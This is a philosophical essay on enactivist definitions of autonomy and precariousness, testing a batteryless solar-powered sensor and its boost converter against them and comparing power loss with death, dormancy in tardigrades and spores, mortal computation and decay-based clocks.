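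Nave argues that these systems pass because the definition covers only what a system does and takes its structure for granted. The robot's need for energy does not rule it out, because neither the hitting nor the swinging secures its electricity, and the robot, ball and pole would all survive without any. She makes the same point about the control centre of the British electricity grid, which holds the voltage of the power lines at 400 kilovolts and runs on electricity itself. If the grid failed for long enough, the centre's backup generators would run out and it would stop working. In Nave's terms, the centre's activity depends on its activity but its existence does not, since its copper and silicon would remain and it could carry on as before once the supply returned, much as a batteryless sensor does in the morning.

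She adopts the idea of a constraint from Montévil, Mossio and Moreno to give the account structure. A constraint channels a process without being changed by it, at least while the process lasts. Ward (2026), in *Modeling non-dual awareness via constraint closure*, gives the example of a pipe, which directs water without pushing it. Constraints make energy useful. Burning coal in the open warms the surrounding air, but the cylinder of a steam engine confines the hot gas so that its expansion drives a wheel.

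An organism's constraints are also products of its activity. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged, so it is a fixed structure on the timescale of that reaction. Over the life of the cell, it deteriorates and the cell has to replace it. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-making structures, assemble new enzymes by following a genetic sequence, and the ribosomes need replacing too.

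Closure of constraints holds when every constraint in a set depends directly on at least one other member, and at least one other member depends on it. Operational closure has the same pattern, but its members are processes rather than structures. Any structure that channels energy or matter from one part of the system to another must belong to the set, and the system's own work must renew it.

Nave shows how demanding this is with an automated digger powered by a water wheel. The digger cuts a channel, and water flowing down the channel turns the wheel. The soil is poor and the channel keeps collapsing, so the digger must keep digging to stay powered. Unlike the swingball robot, this machine maintains a fragile structure that its energy supply depends on. It still lacks closure of constraints, because the digger and the wheel would last without the channel.

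Tornadoes and candle flames fail for a different reason. They fall apart without a continuous flow of energy, but each involves only a simple loop between one process and the structure that shapes it, and cannot maintain the outside conditions on which that loop depends. A current in a heated liquid, for instance, does nothing to preserve the temperature difference that drives it, and stops when that difference disappears. A cell, by contrast, has constraints that work at different speeds. Its membrane changes slowly and maintains the right conditions for the fast reactions inside, which in turn renew the membrane.

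From this Nave concludes that only systems with closure of constraints have their own existence as the goal of their activity. A steam engine can sit idle in a museum indefinitely, but an organism has to keep working or it disintegrates, and it can fail. She thinks this is enough for a basic "ought", so that a bacterium that cannot survive in concentrated ethanol ought to avoid it, whatever anyone thinks.

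This is the most disputable step in the argument. An ice cube cannot last in a hot drink either, but it is odd to say that it ought to stay out of one. On Nave's account, the difference is that the ice cube does no work to keep itself from melting. Someone who thinks talk of goals is only a convenient way to describe complicated mechanisms could accept everything she says about enzymes and membranes and still reject the "ought".

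Nave argues that closure of constraints does not require the chemistry of life on Earth, since constraints can be made of many materials, but the materials must be unstable enough to need rebuilding. A computer model can represent fragile enzymes, but it has no fragile constraints of its own as long as the silicon and metal running it do not depend on the energy passing through them. Nave reaches the same conclusion about simulation as Di Paolo and Thompson, but with a more physical argument.

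### How an enactivist might reply

An enactivist could deny that the original definition ignores structure. Di Paolo and Thompson's main example of a precarious process is the cell membrane, which is a structure, and they emphasise that metabolism must repair it. Nave herself accepts that biological structures are slow processes. The observer applying the procedure would then only need to map the robot's body along with its movements.

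This reply works for the cell but does not exclude the robot. A fuller map would have arrows from the robot's body to the hitting but none back, as with the sun and a plant. The hitting and the swinging would still form a closed group, because by Di Paolo and Thompson's own rule, discovering further processes does not undo a closure already found. To exclude the robot, they would have to require that the structures carrying out the processes also belong to the network, which is very nearly Nave's proposal.

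The external-support clause offers another way to avoid the problem. If the scientist had written "the robot runs its program" on her map instead of "the robot hits the ball", the process would not be precarious, because external support alone, in the form of mains electricity, would keep the program running without the ball. The robot passes only under a description that already mentions the ball.

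But this defence exposes a difficulty in the procedure. Di Paolo and Thompson let the observer decide how to identify processes, and the robot passes under one reasonable description and fails under another. They would need a rule for choosing between descriptions. They could prefer the description that does not build the partner's contribution into the process itself. This gives the right answer for the robot, but biologists often name processes by what they act on, and the rule might count some of those processes as non-precarious too.

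An enactivist could also appeal to the fuller account that accompanies the definition, in which each process in an autonomous system would destroy the others if it ran unchecked. In swingball, the robot's hitting does not threaten the ball's motion, and the ball does not restrain the robot. This separates the robot from an organism, but Di Paolo and Thompson describe this mutual threat and restraint without making it part of the test.

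The most substantial reply is that autonomy should apply to more than living bodies. Varela extended the concept to nervous and immune systems and suggested that it might apply to conversations. De Jaegher and Di Paolo later applied the idea to encounters between people, which can take on a momentum that neither person fully controls. A conversation may keep itself going in the enactive sense, but it does not rebuild the vocal cords it depends on, so requiring closure of constraints for every system would probably exclude it. An enactivist could therefore accept Nave's condition for living bodies and keep the looser one for other systems, but would then need some other reason to deny autonomy to the robot.

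Nave's second complaint is that enactivists often write of a network that regenerates the same processes, whereas organisms alter the network itself. For example, ancestors of the bacterium *E. coli* at some point acquired genes for digesting lactose and began to run on a different set of reactions. She prefers to trace an organism through an unbroken line in which each stage of the network produces the next. This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Nave credits *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) with putting historical development at the centre of the enactive view, and she allows that the existing definition is compatible in principle with a changing network.

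Ward, who uses Nave's theory to explain certain states of meditation, takes a middle position. She thinks closure of processes successfully describes metabolism, but she objects to extending it to nervous systems because this encourages theorists to assume a fixed structure that isn't there. Nave thinks the definition already fails for metabolism.

Under both definitions, a living cell is autonomous. The definitions differ on systems whose activities sustain one another but whose parts would last anyway, which include many machines.

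### The senses compared

| Sense | Question about the system | A case that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Energetic precariousness | Does it depend on an energy flow that may stop? | A lamp |
| Distance from equilibrium, in Bickhard's account | Would it cease to exist on reaching equilibrium? | A candle flame |
| Precariousness within a closed network, as Di Paolo and Thompson define it | Would each process stop without the network, even if all outside support remained? | A living cell and, if Nave is right, a robot playing swingball |
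| Systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, as Beer and Di Paolo distinguish them | Which aspects are built in from the start, and which would disintegrate without ongoing maintenance? | A glider, with the grid and the rule built in |
| Closure of constraints, as Nave applies it | Does the system's own work renew all the structures that channel energy and matter within it? | A living cell |

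## Testing a batteryless sensor against each definition

Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure needs only a list of processes and a way to stop each one, so a researcher could apply it to a real sensor. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a batteryless device, and the application below is original. Villalobos and Dewhurst came closest in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* (2017). They argued that a physical Turing machine, a device that reads and writes symbols by fixed rules, can be operationally closed, and they briefly suggested that someone could design a precarious one.

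*Enactivism computation and autonomy* presents the more usual view that computers fail the precariousness condition because they rely on their makers for maintenance. That reason does not fit a batteryless sensor, since engineers choose these devices for places where nobody will maintain them. If the sensor fails the condition, it must be for another reason.

### Mapping the sensor's processes

Suppose that a solar panel feeds a capacitor through a diode, a component that lets current flow one way only. The processes to map are:

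- harvesting, in which the panel turns light into current
- charging, in which the current fills the capacitor
- voltage regulation, in which a circuit connects the processor at the turn-on voltage and disconnects it at the turn-off voltage
- computing, in which the processor executes instructions
- saving state, in which the processor copies its working values to non-volatile memory
- sensing, in which a thermometer or light meter takes a reading

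Covering the panel stops harvesting and charging immediately. The other processes continue until the capacitor runs down, so the researcher has to wait. In its lowest-power mode, the Washington sensor could run for about three minutes on a full capacitor, and someone who watched it for only one minute would wrongly conclude that it did not need light.

These results give arrows from harvesting to charging and from charging to regulation. Disabling the regulating circuit leaves the processor without a usable supply, which gives an arrow from regulation to computing. Arrows also run from computing to sensing and to saving, because the processor has to request each reading and write each checkpoint.

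Next she looks for arrows in the other direction. When she halts the processor, the panel keeps charging the capacitor, which stores more energy than it would with the processor running. The illustrative device described earlier, for example, loses stored energy while its processor runs and gains it while the processor is off. Computing therefore affects charging only by hindering it. A broken thermometer does not stop the processor either, although the program may record meaningless readings.

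The enabling relations therefore run one way, from the light to the computation. Di Paolo and Thompson allow a closed network to have by-products, which are processes that the network enables but that don't help enable it. Computing and sensing resemble these by-products, but the sensor has no closed network that could produce them.

Other designs change the map without closing it. *Energy-Driven Computing*, by Sliper, Cetinkaya and colleagues, describes "power-neutral" devices, which adjust their power use from moment to moment to match the harvest. One, built around a small processor, needed no capacitor beyond those already in its circuit, so its map would have no arrow from charging to computing. The paper also describes a bicycle trip counter that gets its energy when a magnet on the wheel passes a coil on the fork. Each pass both powers the counter and is the event it counts, so harvesting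 and sensing become one process. The map is still not closed, because the wheel turns whether or not the counter is working.

### Computing and saving state

Saving state is the most likely place to find a loop of dependence. A long program cannot finish without saving state, and saving state depends on computing because the processor does the saving. A researcher who labelled one process "getting through the program" and the other "saving state" would conclude that each depends on the other.

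If she now disables the code that saves the processor's progress, the processor still starts whenever the capacitor reaches the turn-on voltage, runs until the voltage falls too low, and starts again from the beginning. Harvested power alone keeps it executing instructions, so computing is not precarious under the external-support clause, and the loop fails the test.

Some devices show this without any intervention. In steady sunlight, a device that saves only when its voltage falls, which Sliper and colleagues call "reactive", might compute all day without saving anything.

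The label "getting through the program" has the same fault as describing Nave's swingball robot as "hitting the ball", because it already includes the partner's contribution. A defender of the loop could reply that getting through the program does stop when saving stops, but if the panel supplies enough power to prevent outages, the device gets through the program without saving.

Finishing a program also matters only to whoever wants its result. A processor that repeats the start of a program forever uses about as much energy as one that reaches the end, and it is in no worse physical condition.

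### A converter that runs on the energy it collects

Many harvesting devices have a boost converter between the panel and the capacitor, because the panel's voltage is too low to charge the capacitor directly. The converter lets current build up in a coil and then interrupts it, which pushes charge into the capacitor at a higher voltage. It does this up to about a million times a second, and the control circuit that times the switching also needs power.

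One such chip runs on power from the capacitor it is filling, according to its data sheet, Texas Instruments' *BQ25504 Ultra Low-Power Boost Converter With Battery Management For Energy Harvester Applications*. Once the capacitor is above about 1.8 volts, the chip can keep harvesting from a panel that supplies as little as 130 millivolts.

If the capacitor is empty, the main control circuit has no power, so a separate cold-start circuit, which runs directly on the panel's output, has to charge the capacitor to 1.8 volts. This circuit typically needs an input of 600 millivolts, and some chips may need 700. The data sheet for a related chip, Texas Instruments' *bq25570* (2013), gives the same typical starting voltage and a minimum of 100 millivolts to keep running.

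The two voltages of the first chip divide its behaviour as follows.

| Panel voltage | If the capacitor is above about 1.8 volts | If the capacitor is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 130 millivolts | It runs down | It stays empty |
| 130 to 600 millivolts | It stays charged, provided that the panel supplies more than the device uses | It stays empty |
| Above 600 millivolts | It stays charged, with the same proviso | The cold-start circuit fills it, given about 15 microwatts, and the main converter takes over |

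Between 130 and 600 millivolts, the converter can keep running but cannot restart. A single silicon solar cell gives roughly half a volt in good light and less in dim light, so a device with only one cell might always be in this range.

The researcher can run the procedure with the panel at a steady 300 millivolts and the capacitor at 3 volts. If she stops the control circuit, charging stops, because 300 millivolts cannot push charge into a capacitor at 3 volts. She therefore draws an arrow from control to charging.

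To test the other direction, she leaves the control circuit alone and diverts the converter's output away from the capacitor. The control circuit keeps running on stored charge. With nothing coming in, the chip draws about 330 billionths of an amp, so a 100-microfarad capacitor would take about four minutes to fall from 3 volts to 2.2, the lowest voltage at which a designer can set the chip to disconnect its main store. A much smaller capacitor, which stays connected, keeps the control circuit running for a few more seconds. Then the voltage drops below 1.8 volts and the control circuit stops, which gives an arrow from charging to control.

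Control and charging therefore form a closed loop. Each is precarious, because neither restarts once both have stopped, even though the light is unchanged and the panel still supplies 300 millivolts. Light is necessary but not sufficient for the loop, as sunlight is for photosynthesis. Under a literal reading of Di Paolo and Thompson's definition, the two processes form an autonomous system.

The processor is outside the loop. It depends on the converter, which would run longer without it. If the processor uses more power than the panel supplies, it can drain the capacitor below 1.8 volts and stop the loop. Texas Instruments recommends an extra switch to keep the rest of the device disconnected until the capacitor has enough charge. If any part of this sensor is autonomous, it is the power supply rather than the part that measures and computes.

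### Why the converter's pass is a thin one

A panel with two cells in series might supply more than 600 millivolts at noon. If the capacitor then emptied, the cold-start circuit would refill it. In that light, either the main control circuit or the cold-start circuit can charge the capacitor, and the cold-start circuit works without the loop. The converter is therefore precarious in dim light but not in bright light, and a passing cloud could change its status without altering anything inside it.

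The definition allows the converter to be autonomous only when the light is dim, just as it allows breathing to stop being precarious while a ventilator is running. But a patient on a ventilator still has a precarious metabolism, whereas the converter has no other processes that would keep it autonomous when the light improves. The definition is meant to pick out individuals, and it is hard to believe that a chip becomes one whenever the light dims.

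Precariousness of this kind is also easy to produce. A designer could make the loop precarious at every light level by leaving out the cold-start circuit. A capacitor that ran down would then stay empty until somebody attached a charged one. This supports Villalobos and Dewhurst's suggestion that a precarious computing machine is possible, though here the precariousness comes only from removing a useful part.

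The converter also resembles an organism in its mutual restraint, which the swingball robot and its ball lack. Unlimited charging would eventually damage the store, so the control circuit stops charging at an upper voltage. At a lower voltage, it disconnects the store to keep it from draining too far.

The chip compares the capacitor's voltage with limits that the designer sets by choosing resistors. The loop did not produce those resistors, and if their values were wrong, it would keep applying the wrong limits until it damaged the capacitor. Even if an enactivist added mutual restraint to the formal definition, the definition would still include this converter, though only as a borderline case.

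### Energy, upkeep and rebuilding

The sensor is energetically precarious because it may lose its source of light. Only part of it meets Bickhard's test, which concerns what would cease to exist at equilibrium. If the sensor is left in a dark drawer, its stored charge and the contents of its volatile memory disappear, but the hardware remains.

Beer and Di Paolo's distinction between what is built in and what needs maintenance gives a similar division. If we take the hardware as given, as we take the grid and the rule as given when studying a glider in the Game of Life, the fragile parts are the capacitor's charge, the contents of volatile memory and the converter's switching. The charge leaks away unless it is topped up, and the memory and the switching also need energy to continue. The panel, the coil and the chip need no energy to stay as they are.

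Closure of constraints concerns those parts. The sensor has many constraints. A junction inside the panel separates electric charges, the capacitor's insulator holds them apart, the coil and its switch raise the voltage, and transistors steer the current through the processor.

A batteryless sensor's panel, capacitor and chip do not depend on its work for their production or repair. They are made in factories, and the harvested energy goes into readings, radio signals and switching. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat.

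The sensor's activity tends to wear out its parts, since repeated charging ages the capacitor and writing checkpoints wears out flash memory. These constraints decay, as enzymes do in a cell. But a working cell also makes more enzymes, while the sensor's work only makes its parts age faster.

A checkpoint is the best candidate for an exception. The device's own work produces it, and it determines what the processor does after an outage, much like the channel that Nave's digger keeps digging to bring water to its wheel. But it doesn't qualify, for the same reason the channel doesn't. The processor that writes the checkpoint and the memory cells that hold it would exist without it.

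A device could periodically rewrite its entire program to guard against memory faults. The program would then be another structure that the device maintains, but the hardware doing the rewriting would still need no maintenance from the program.

### A candle flame and a living cell

A candle flame does better than the sensor on most of these tests. It depends on fuel and oxygen, and every part of it needs upkeep. Its burning and vaporising also form a closed loop in ordinary conditions, while the sensor's converter forms one only within a certain range of voltages.

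In dim light, the converter is rather like a flame. Both keep going once started but need something more to start, such as a match for the flame or brighter light for the converter. Unlike the flame, the chip still exists after the process stops.

Even so, few people think a flame has goals. *Living systems* points out that we do not say a candle flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself. A flame is more fragile than the converter, so if it has no goals, the converter's fragility is poor evidence that the converter has any.

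Nave denies that a flame has closure of constraints, but some critics argue that a more thorough analysis shows that it does. If they are right, the strictest test is looser than Nave thinks. The sensor still fails it, because it does not produce any part of its panel, whereas a flame helps to produce the updraught that brings it oxygen.

A living cell passes every test because its processes sustain one another in a way the sensor's do not. Its energy-releasing reactions power the building of enzymes, without which those reactions would run far too slowly. Nave notes that a cell usually has some spare enzymes or stored energy, so a small shortfall need not harm it. But if one of the linked processes fails completely, the others fail too, and the cell starts to fall apart.

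The sensor's capacitor also provides a reserve against an energy shortfall, but the sensor's parts do not start to fall apart when the reserve runs out.

Nave's example of self-correction in cells can be compared with the converter's voltage limits. When a cell's metabolism speeds up, pressure inside the cell rises. The higher pressure makes the membrane more permeable, more waste escapes, and the pressure falls again. Both systems bring a quantity back within bounds, but the cell's metabolism also makes the membrane that regulates the pressure.

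| Test | Solar-powered sensor | Candle flame | Living cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on an energy flow that may stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has processes or states that need upkeep | Some, such as stored charge and volatile memory | Yes, throughout | Yes, throughout |
| Ceases to exist at equilibrium | The hardware does not | Yes | Yes |
| Contains a closed network of precarious processes | Only in the converter, when the panel's voltage is too low to restart it | Yes, or very nearly | Yes |
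| Has closure of constraints | No | No, according to Nave, though critics dispute this | Yes |

### Does the choice of processes decide the result?

One objection is that the analyst chose which processes to count. The first map had no loop because it left out the converter. Splitting the converter into control and charging produced a loop, which a researcher who treated the power supply as a single process would have missed. If the result depends on how the researcher divides the device, it may reflect those choices more than the sensor itself.

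Di Paolo and Thompson reply in *The Enactive Approach* that the observer chooses which processes to map but not the pattern of arrows between them. A map that omits the converter is incomplete but does not contradict the fuller map. At 300 millivolts, the capacitor will run down if the control circuit stops, even if the map has no arrow showing that dependence.

The reply answers the objection of arbitrariness well, and it also supports the negative result for computing. The capacitor fills faster when the processor is off, so no relabelling can make the processor count as charging it.

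If a closed loop counts wherever it occurs, though, many small loops will count too. The volatile memory in most small processors is static memory, which stores each bit in a pair of circuits. Each circuit's output holds the other in its current state, and if either fails, the bit is lost even with the power on. The pair therefore seems to meet the definition in bright light as well as dim, and so do millions of similar pairs in a laptop's processor.

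Di Paolo and Thompson could say that a memory bit is the wrong place to look for closure. They write that closure is not arbitrary "if we observe it at the right level". The right level is easy to find for a cell, because biologists already know that the cell is what they want to explain, but the procedure gives researchers no way to decide whether to look at a sensor's memory bit, its converter or the whole device.

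They could solve this by requiring the network to maintain the structures its processes depend on, which would bring them close to Nave's position again. The choice of processes would then make little difference to the sensor's result. A memory bit depends on the transistors that hold it, and the converter depends on its coil, its switch and the panel, but the sensor's own work maintains none of these parts.

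## Power loss compared with death and dormancy

The sensor's parts stay intact when its energy runs out, but the power failure still looks a little like death because a sensor with an empty capacitor, like a dead animal, can no longer sense or do anything. Whether the two are alike in other ways depends on what death involves.

### Mortality as a terminal state

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines mortality in a way that applies to machines as well as animals. It uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. An agent has sensors, a policy that chooses actions based on what the sensors detect, and actuators that carry out those actions. In a terminal state, all three have stopped working.

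Simulated agents often reach terminal states in training. When a simulated robot falls over, for example, the simulator typically stands it up and starts another attempt. Christov-Moore and colleagues don't count this as mortality, because they consider an agent mortal only if it faces states from which it cannot continue and from which recovery "does not occur through external reset".

By this definition, a blackout is not death. The sensor restarts when the light returns and does nothing in the dark to bring this about, so its recovery is an external reset. If sunrise counts as an ordinary event and not a reset, then the sensor recovers without one, and the dark state is even less terminal.

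Christov-Moore and colleagues add that terminality is "agent-relative". A state is terminal from the agent's own perspective if the agent has lost all capacity to act, recover or influence what happens next, even if outside help may restore parts of the system. That describes a sensor in the dark quite well, so the comparison with death seems to hold after all.

It is hard to know what "own perspective" could mean for a program of less than a kilobyte. If it means what the agent could do unaided, a person in cardiac arrest is in a terminal state even if a paramedic restarts the heart a minute later, though most people would say this person nearly died. The remark makes more sense for agents that predict the results of their actions. An animal deciding whether to cross a river cannot count on rescue, so it should treat drowning as final. The sensor makes no such predictions, and its designers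 have it save its work because they expect the light to return.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also treat irreversibility as a matter of degree: the more time and energy a change takes to undo, the more irreversible it is. Smashing a glass jar, for example, is harder to undo than taking off its lid. A terminal state is the extreme case, which no reasonable amount of time or energy could undo. By this measure, even a boost converter without a cold-start circuit is easy to revive, since charging a 100-microfarad capacitor to the necessary 1.8 volts takes only 0.16 millijoules.

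### What a device can lose

A device with a recent checkpoint loses very little in an outage. It repeats any work done since the checkpoint and carries on. Its sensors, policy and actuators work as before, so the outage is closer to a pause than to a death.

A device that saves nothing starts again from the beginning after losing power. Suppose a solar-powered device keeps a running average of the day's temperatures in volatile memory. When it loses power at sunset, the average is permanently erased, but the sensors, policy and actuators all work again in the morning.

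The loss is greater if the device learns. For example, it might adjust the temperature at which it raises an alarm and keep the new setting in volatile memory. An outage would then erase part of its policy by restoring the factory setting, which resembles amnesia more than death.

A memory fault might instead erase the program, leaving the processor with no valid instructions to run when the light returns. Someone with a copy of the program could still restore it, so whether the loss is terminal depends on whether a copy exists outside the device. If the engineers deleted their last copy a month after the fault, the loss would become terminal without any change inside the device. A dead mouse's condition does not depend on external records in this way.

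Worn-out hardware is the closest equivalent to death in these devices. Maruszewski and colleagues model capacitors that lose between 20% and 50% of their original capacity in a year. At the slower rate, the main capacitor of the illustrative device described earlier would lose about 6% in just under four months. One charge would then run out before the device could finish a task that needs 0.3 seconds. In the same light as before, the device would start the task and fail in every burst, even though all its parts still worked to some degree. Replacing the capacitor would fix this, but if the processor burned out, repairing the sensor would more or less mean replacing it.

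The most deathlike of these losses comes from wear and has little to do with the energy supply. A sensor that spends more time in the dark wears out its capacitor more slowly because it goes through fewer charging cycles.

### Organisms that stop and start again

The sensor's ability to restart is a reason not to compare an outage with death. But some organisms also stop almost completely and start again, and biologists still classify them as living things.

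Tardigrades are tiny animals that stay active only while a film of water surrounds them. When the water evaporates, they contract into a compact form called a tun and lose more than 95% of their body water. Their metabolism then drops to an unmeasurable level. *Proteomic Analysis of Tardigrades* describes this as a "reversible standstill" of life, and biologists call such states cryptobiosis. *Antioxidant Defense in the Toughest Animals on the Earth* gives the formal definition of cryptobiosis as life without metabolism, but the review also refers more cautiously to a "near-undetectable rate". The caution is sensible because metabolism might continue at a rate too low for instruments to detect.

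Dormant microbes differ in how completely their activity stops. Youk (2026), in *Dry versus wet dormancy*, compares the spores of a bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, with those of baker's yeast. Water makes up about 35% of the weight of the bacterial spore's core, compared with about 80% after germination. Molecules in the dry core can hardly move, so most reactions nearly stop. Researchers widely believe that the core contains no usable ATP, though this is difficult to measure in a single spore. Yeast spores stay moist and slowly continue to make proteins, but they do not grow or divide. Youk suggests that something keeps this activity below the level needed for growth.

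Other spores may use a little energy. *A Waking Review* reports experiments in which spores of the soil bacterium *Streptomyces avermitilis* oxidised hydrogen from the air, apparently for maintenance, but adds that it is still unclear whether dormant *Streptomyces* spores have a limited metabolism or none.

Biologists also disagree about how spores restart. In the usual account, metabolism resumes late, after the spore has sensed nutrients and taken up water. Gupta, Caldbeck and colleagues (2025) used light to monitor energy-handling enzymes inside intact spores and found that energy metabolism begins at the start of germination (*Early activation of bioenergetic metabolism powers bacterial spore germination*). Youk's review, published five months later, still places water uptake first.

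*B. subtilis* spores carry a chemical reserve, 3-phosphoglyceric acid, from which they make ATP early in germination, according to *Role of Bacillus subtilis Spore Core Water Content and pH*. This reserve partly serves the same purpose as a sensor's capacitor. Some researchers had suggested a closer parallel, in which a spore remembers earlier exposure to nutrients through a rise in its electrical potential. Li, He and colleagues (2023) dispute the evidence in *Thioflavin-T does not report on electrochemical potential and memory*, arguing that the dye used in those experiments does not reveal the potential.

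### Damage and repair

Drying slows the reactions that damage cells, but it also stops repair. *Molecular timekeepers* describes how damage to a dry seed's DNA slowly builds up in storage, especially in humid conditions. When the seed takes up water, its metabolism restarts and a burst of reactive oxygen does further harm. *Seed longevity and genome damage* (Waterworth, Balobaid and West, 2024) explains that the longer a seed is stored, the less likely it is to germinate, until it no longer can.

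Tardigrades show a similar pattern. *Mechanisms of Desiccation Tolerance* reports that a long period of drying causes significant DNA damage but a short one does not. The protein Dsup binds to the animals' DNA and gives it some protection. Repair seems to happen mainly during revival. *Towards Decrypting Cryptobiosis* reports that in one species, several DNA-repair genes were more active during rehydration than during drying.

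Experiments that remove repair genes show how much revival depends on DNA repair. *Seed DNA damage responses promote germination and growth in Arabidopsis thaliana* found that all the major DNA-repair pathways affect how long this small plant's seeds stay viable, and that repairing breaks through both strands matters most. *Bacillus subtilis Spore Resistance to Simulated Mars Surface Conditions* exposed spores to an artificial Martian environment with strong ultraviolet light. Spores lacking one of three repair systems were roughly 35, 80 or 300 times as sensitive as normal spores, depending on the system. Without the ultraviolet light, spores lacking one way of rejoining broken DNA were still about 30 times as sensitive. Conditions on Mars are extreme, so these numbers do not apply to spores in soil, but the experiment shows that a revived cell has to repair its DNA.

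### Whether stopping separates organisms from devices

The ability to stop and restart does not distinguish devices from organisms. If it showed that a sensor had nothing at stake, it would show the same of a dried tardigrade. Dormancy also complicates Nave's contrast between a steam engine, which can sit idle in a museum, and an organism, which must keep working or disintegrate. Spores can survive for hundreds of years while doing almost no work.

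Nave could reply that a dormant organism still deteriorates, though very slowly. But electronic hardware deteriorates too, so decay alone does not distinguish the two either.

Bacteria and sensors differ more clearly in how they enter and leave the inactive state. Youk emphasises that a bacterium forms a spore through a genetic programme that involves many genes and takes several hours, during which the cell remodels its interior. A sensor also prepares for a shortage, by saving a checkpoint when it detects a falling voltage, but it writes to a memory made in a factory, whereas the cell builds the structure that will preserve it. On revival, the cell uses some of its first energy to repair damage, and then grows. The sensor reloads its working values and continues with the same ageing parts. Its start-up code may reject a half-written checkpoint, but this repairs only stored information.

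This way of drawing the line is awkward for a dormant spore, which isn't repairing anything and never will if it never germinates. Youk says that it keeps a "nonequilibrium capacity", the ability to start and sustain an active life when conditions allow. An enactivist could say that this capacity is enough to make the spore autonomous, or that the spore loses its autonomy and regains it on waking. The second answer fits the wording of Di Paolo and Thompson's definition better, because the definition concerns processes and most of the spore's processes have stopped.

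It seems preferable to treat the capacity for self-maintenance as enough for autonomy, even while it is inactive. Otherwise a tardigrade would cease to be an autonomous individual every time its moss dried out, although it is plainly the same animal when the rain comes. This choice doesn't make the sensor autonomous, because on waking it can measure and transmit but not maintain itself.

### Mortal computation

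An engineer could load the last checkpoint from a worn-out sensor into an identical new one, or into a thousand of them, and each would continue from the same point. Most computing depends on this separation of software from hardware.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on a learning method called the forward-forward algorithm. In his description, which Kleiner (2024) quotes in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, a network learns by using the peculiarities of the hardware it runs on, so its learned weights are useful only on that hardware and the computation "dies with the hardware".

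The attraction of mortal computation is lower energy use. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, report that moving data between a separate memory chip and a processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on it. Analog hardware can avoid much of this movement by storing each weight where the multiplication happens, as a component's conductance (how easily current flows through it). But no two components are exactly alike. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) explains that weights copied to another chip therefore come out slightly wrong, so engineers have to train or at least fine-tune the network on the system that will run it. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) reports Hinton's argument that mortal computation might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

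Kleiner points out that Hinton's idea has two readings. A mortal computation might be an ordinary one whose details an outsider does not know. In that case, someone who measured every component could in principle work out how to move it to another chip, so its mortality would depend on what other people knew, much as the erased program's fate depended on their files. Or it might use physical features of the hardware that the standard theory of computation leaves out, and then copying could fail even if someone knew every detail.

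Besides software that cannot be copied, Ororbia and Friston's mortal computer has a boundary with its surroundings, keeps certain internal conditions within limits, acts to obtain resources, and uses a learning method designed together with its hardware. In the most demanding of their three classes, which they call autopoietic, it also repairs and replicates itself.

One device does lose its hardware when the power fails. When experimenters passed a current between platinum electrodes in a dish of acidic solution, iron threads grew between the electrodes. Threads that carried no current dissolved. The longer a network of threads had been growing stably, the more slowly it broke down and the faster it regained its original form when the current was reset. The threads resemble a candle flame more than a sensor because they need current to exist as well as to work. But they depended on the experimenters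 to supply that current.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, defends a strong form of mortal computation in which a system's physical energy changes directly carry out its thinking. He compares a digital computer to a sign made of flaming letters. The message lies in the shape of the letters, so anything else that glowed could replace the fire, and the fire burns the same whatever the letters spell. A checkpoint fits this comparison because it is a pattern of bits that any suitable memory can hold. Although it depends on sunlight, a batteryless sensor with ordinary digital memory is as immortal in Hinton's sense as a server in a data centre.

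Mortality in Hinton's sense and vulnerability to power loss are independent. An analog chip could store its weights in components that keep their settings without power. It would then keep what it had learned through an outage, but lose it if the chip broke. Conversely, the running average in the sensor's volatile memory disappears every evening, although the program could have copied it at any time before sunset.

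A machine can also be impossible to copy or repair without doing anything to maintain itself. *Physical Foundation Models* discusses large neural networks built permanently into hardware and predicts that microscopic repairs to them will be practically impossible, though engineers could probably still replace whole modules.

### Clocks that run on decay

Ordinary electronic clocks need continuous power, so a sensor normally has no record of how long it was off. This matters because a temperature reading from two seconds ago may still be useful when one from last night is not. *Persistent Clocks for Batteryless Sensing Devices* (2016) introduced two timers that need no power during an outage. One estimates the time elapsed from how far the contents of the processor's static memory have faded, and the other from how much charge a small dedicated capacitor has lost. Both kept time accurately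 through outages of up to 45 seconds.

In the capacitor version, charge leaks away at a predictable rate, so the elapsed time is

t = R × C × ln(V_start / V_now)

Here R is the resistance through which the charge leaks, C the capacitance, V_start the voltage when the power failed and V_now the voltage when it returned. If R × C is 60 seconds, a fall from 3 volts to 1.5 means about 42 seconds have passed. Measuring a longer outage takes a larger capacitor and more energy to charge it. The clock also becomes less accurate as the capacitor ages. Once the capacitor has lost 20% of its capacitance, it drains faster, and a 60-second outage registers as 75 seconds.

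FLINT, which Maruszewski and colleagues described in July 2026, uses fading magnetism instead. It is built from magnetic tunnel junctions, each with two thin magnetic layers separated by an insulating barrier. One layer's magnetic direction is fixed, while the other's can match or oppose it, and the junction's resistance is higher when they are opposed. In a memory chip these directions must hold, but FLINT's junctions are weak enough for ordinary heat to flip them at random. The average time before a flip depends on the junction's size and materials, not on stored charge.

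One junction would be a poor clock, so FLINT uses four arrays of 16,384 junctions each. The average time before a junction flips is about 10 seconds in the fastest array and 196 seconds in the slowest. Just before shutdown, a pulse of current sets all the junctions to the high-resistance state. During the outage they flip one by one, so the array drifts towards an even mixture of high- and low-resistance junctions and its resistance falls. On restart, the device measures each array's resistance, looks up the corresponding time in a table made beforehand, and combines the four results.

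In simulation, the FLINT clock could measure outages of up to 938 seconds (about 16 minutes) with an average error within 10%. Resetting and reading it took about one microjoule. The team tested 21 junctions and checked that their model reproduced the measured behaviour, but did not build the complete clock. In a simulated year of taking readings every minute, a capacitor clock made 16 to 52 times as many scheduling mistakes as FLINT, depending on how fast the capacitor aged.

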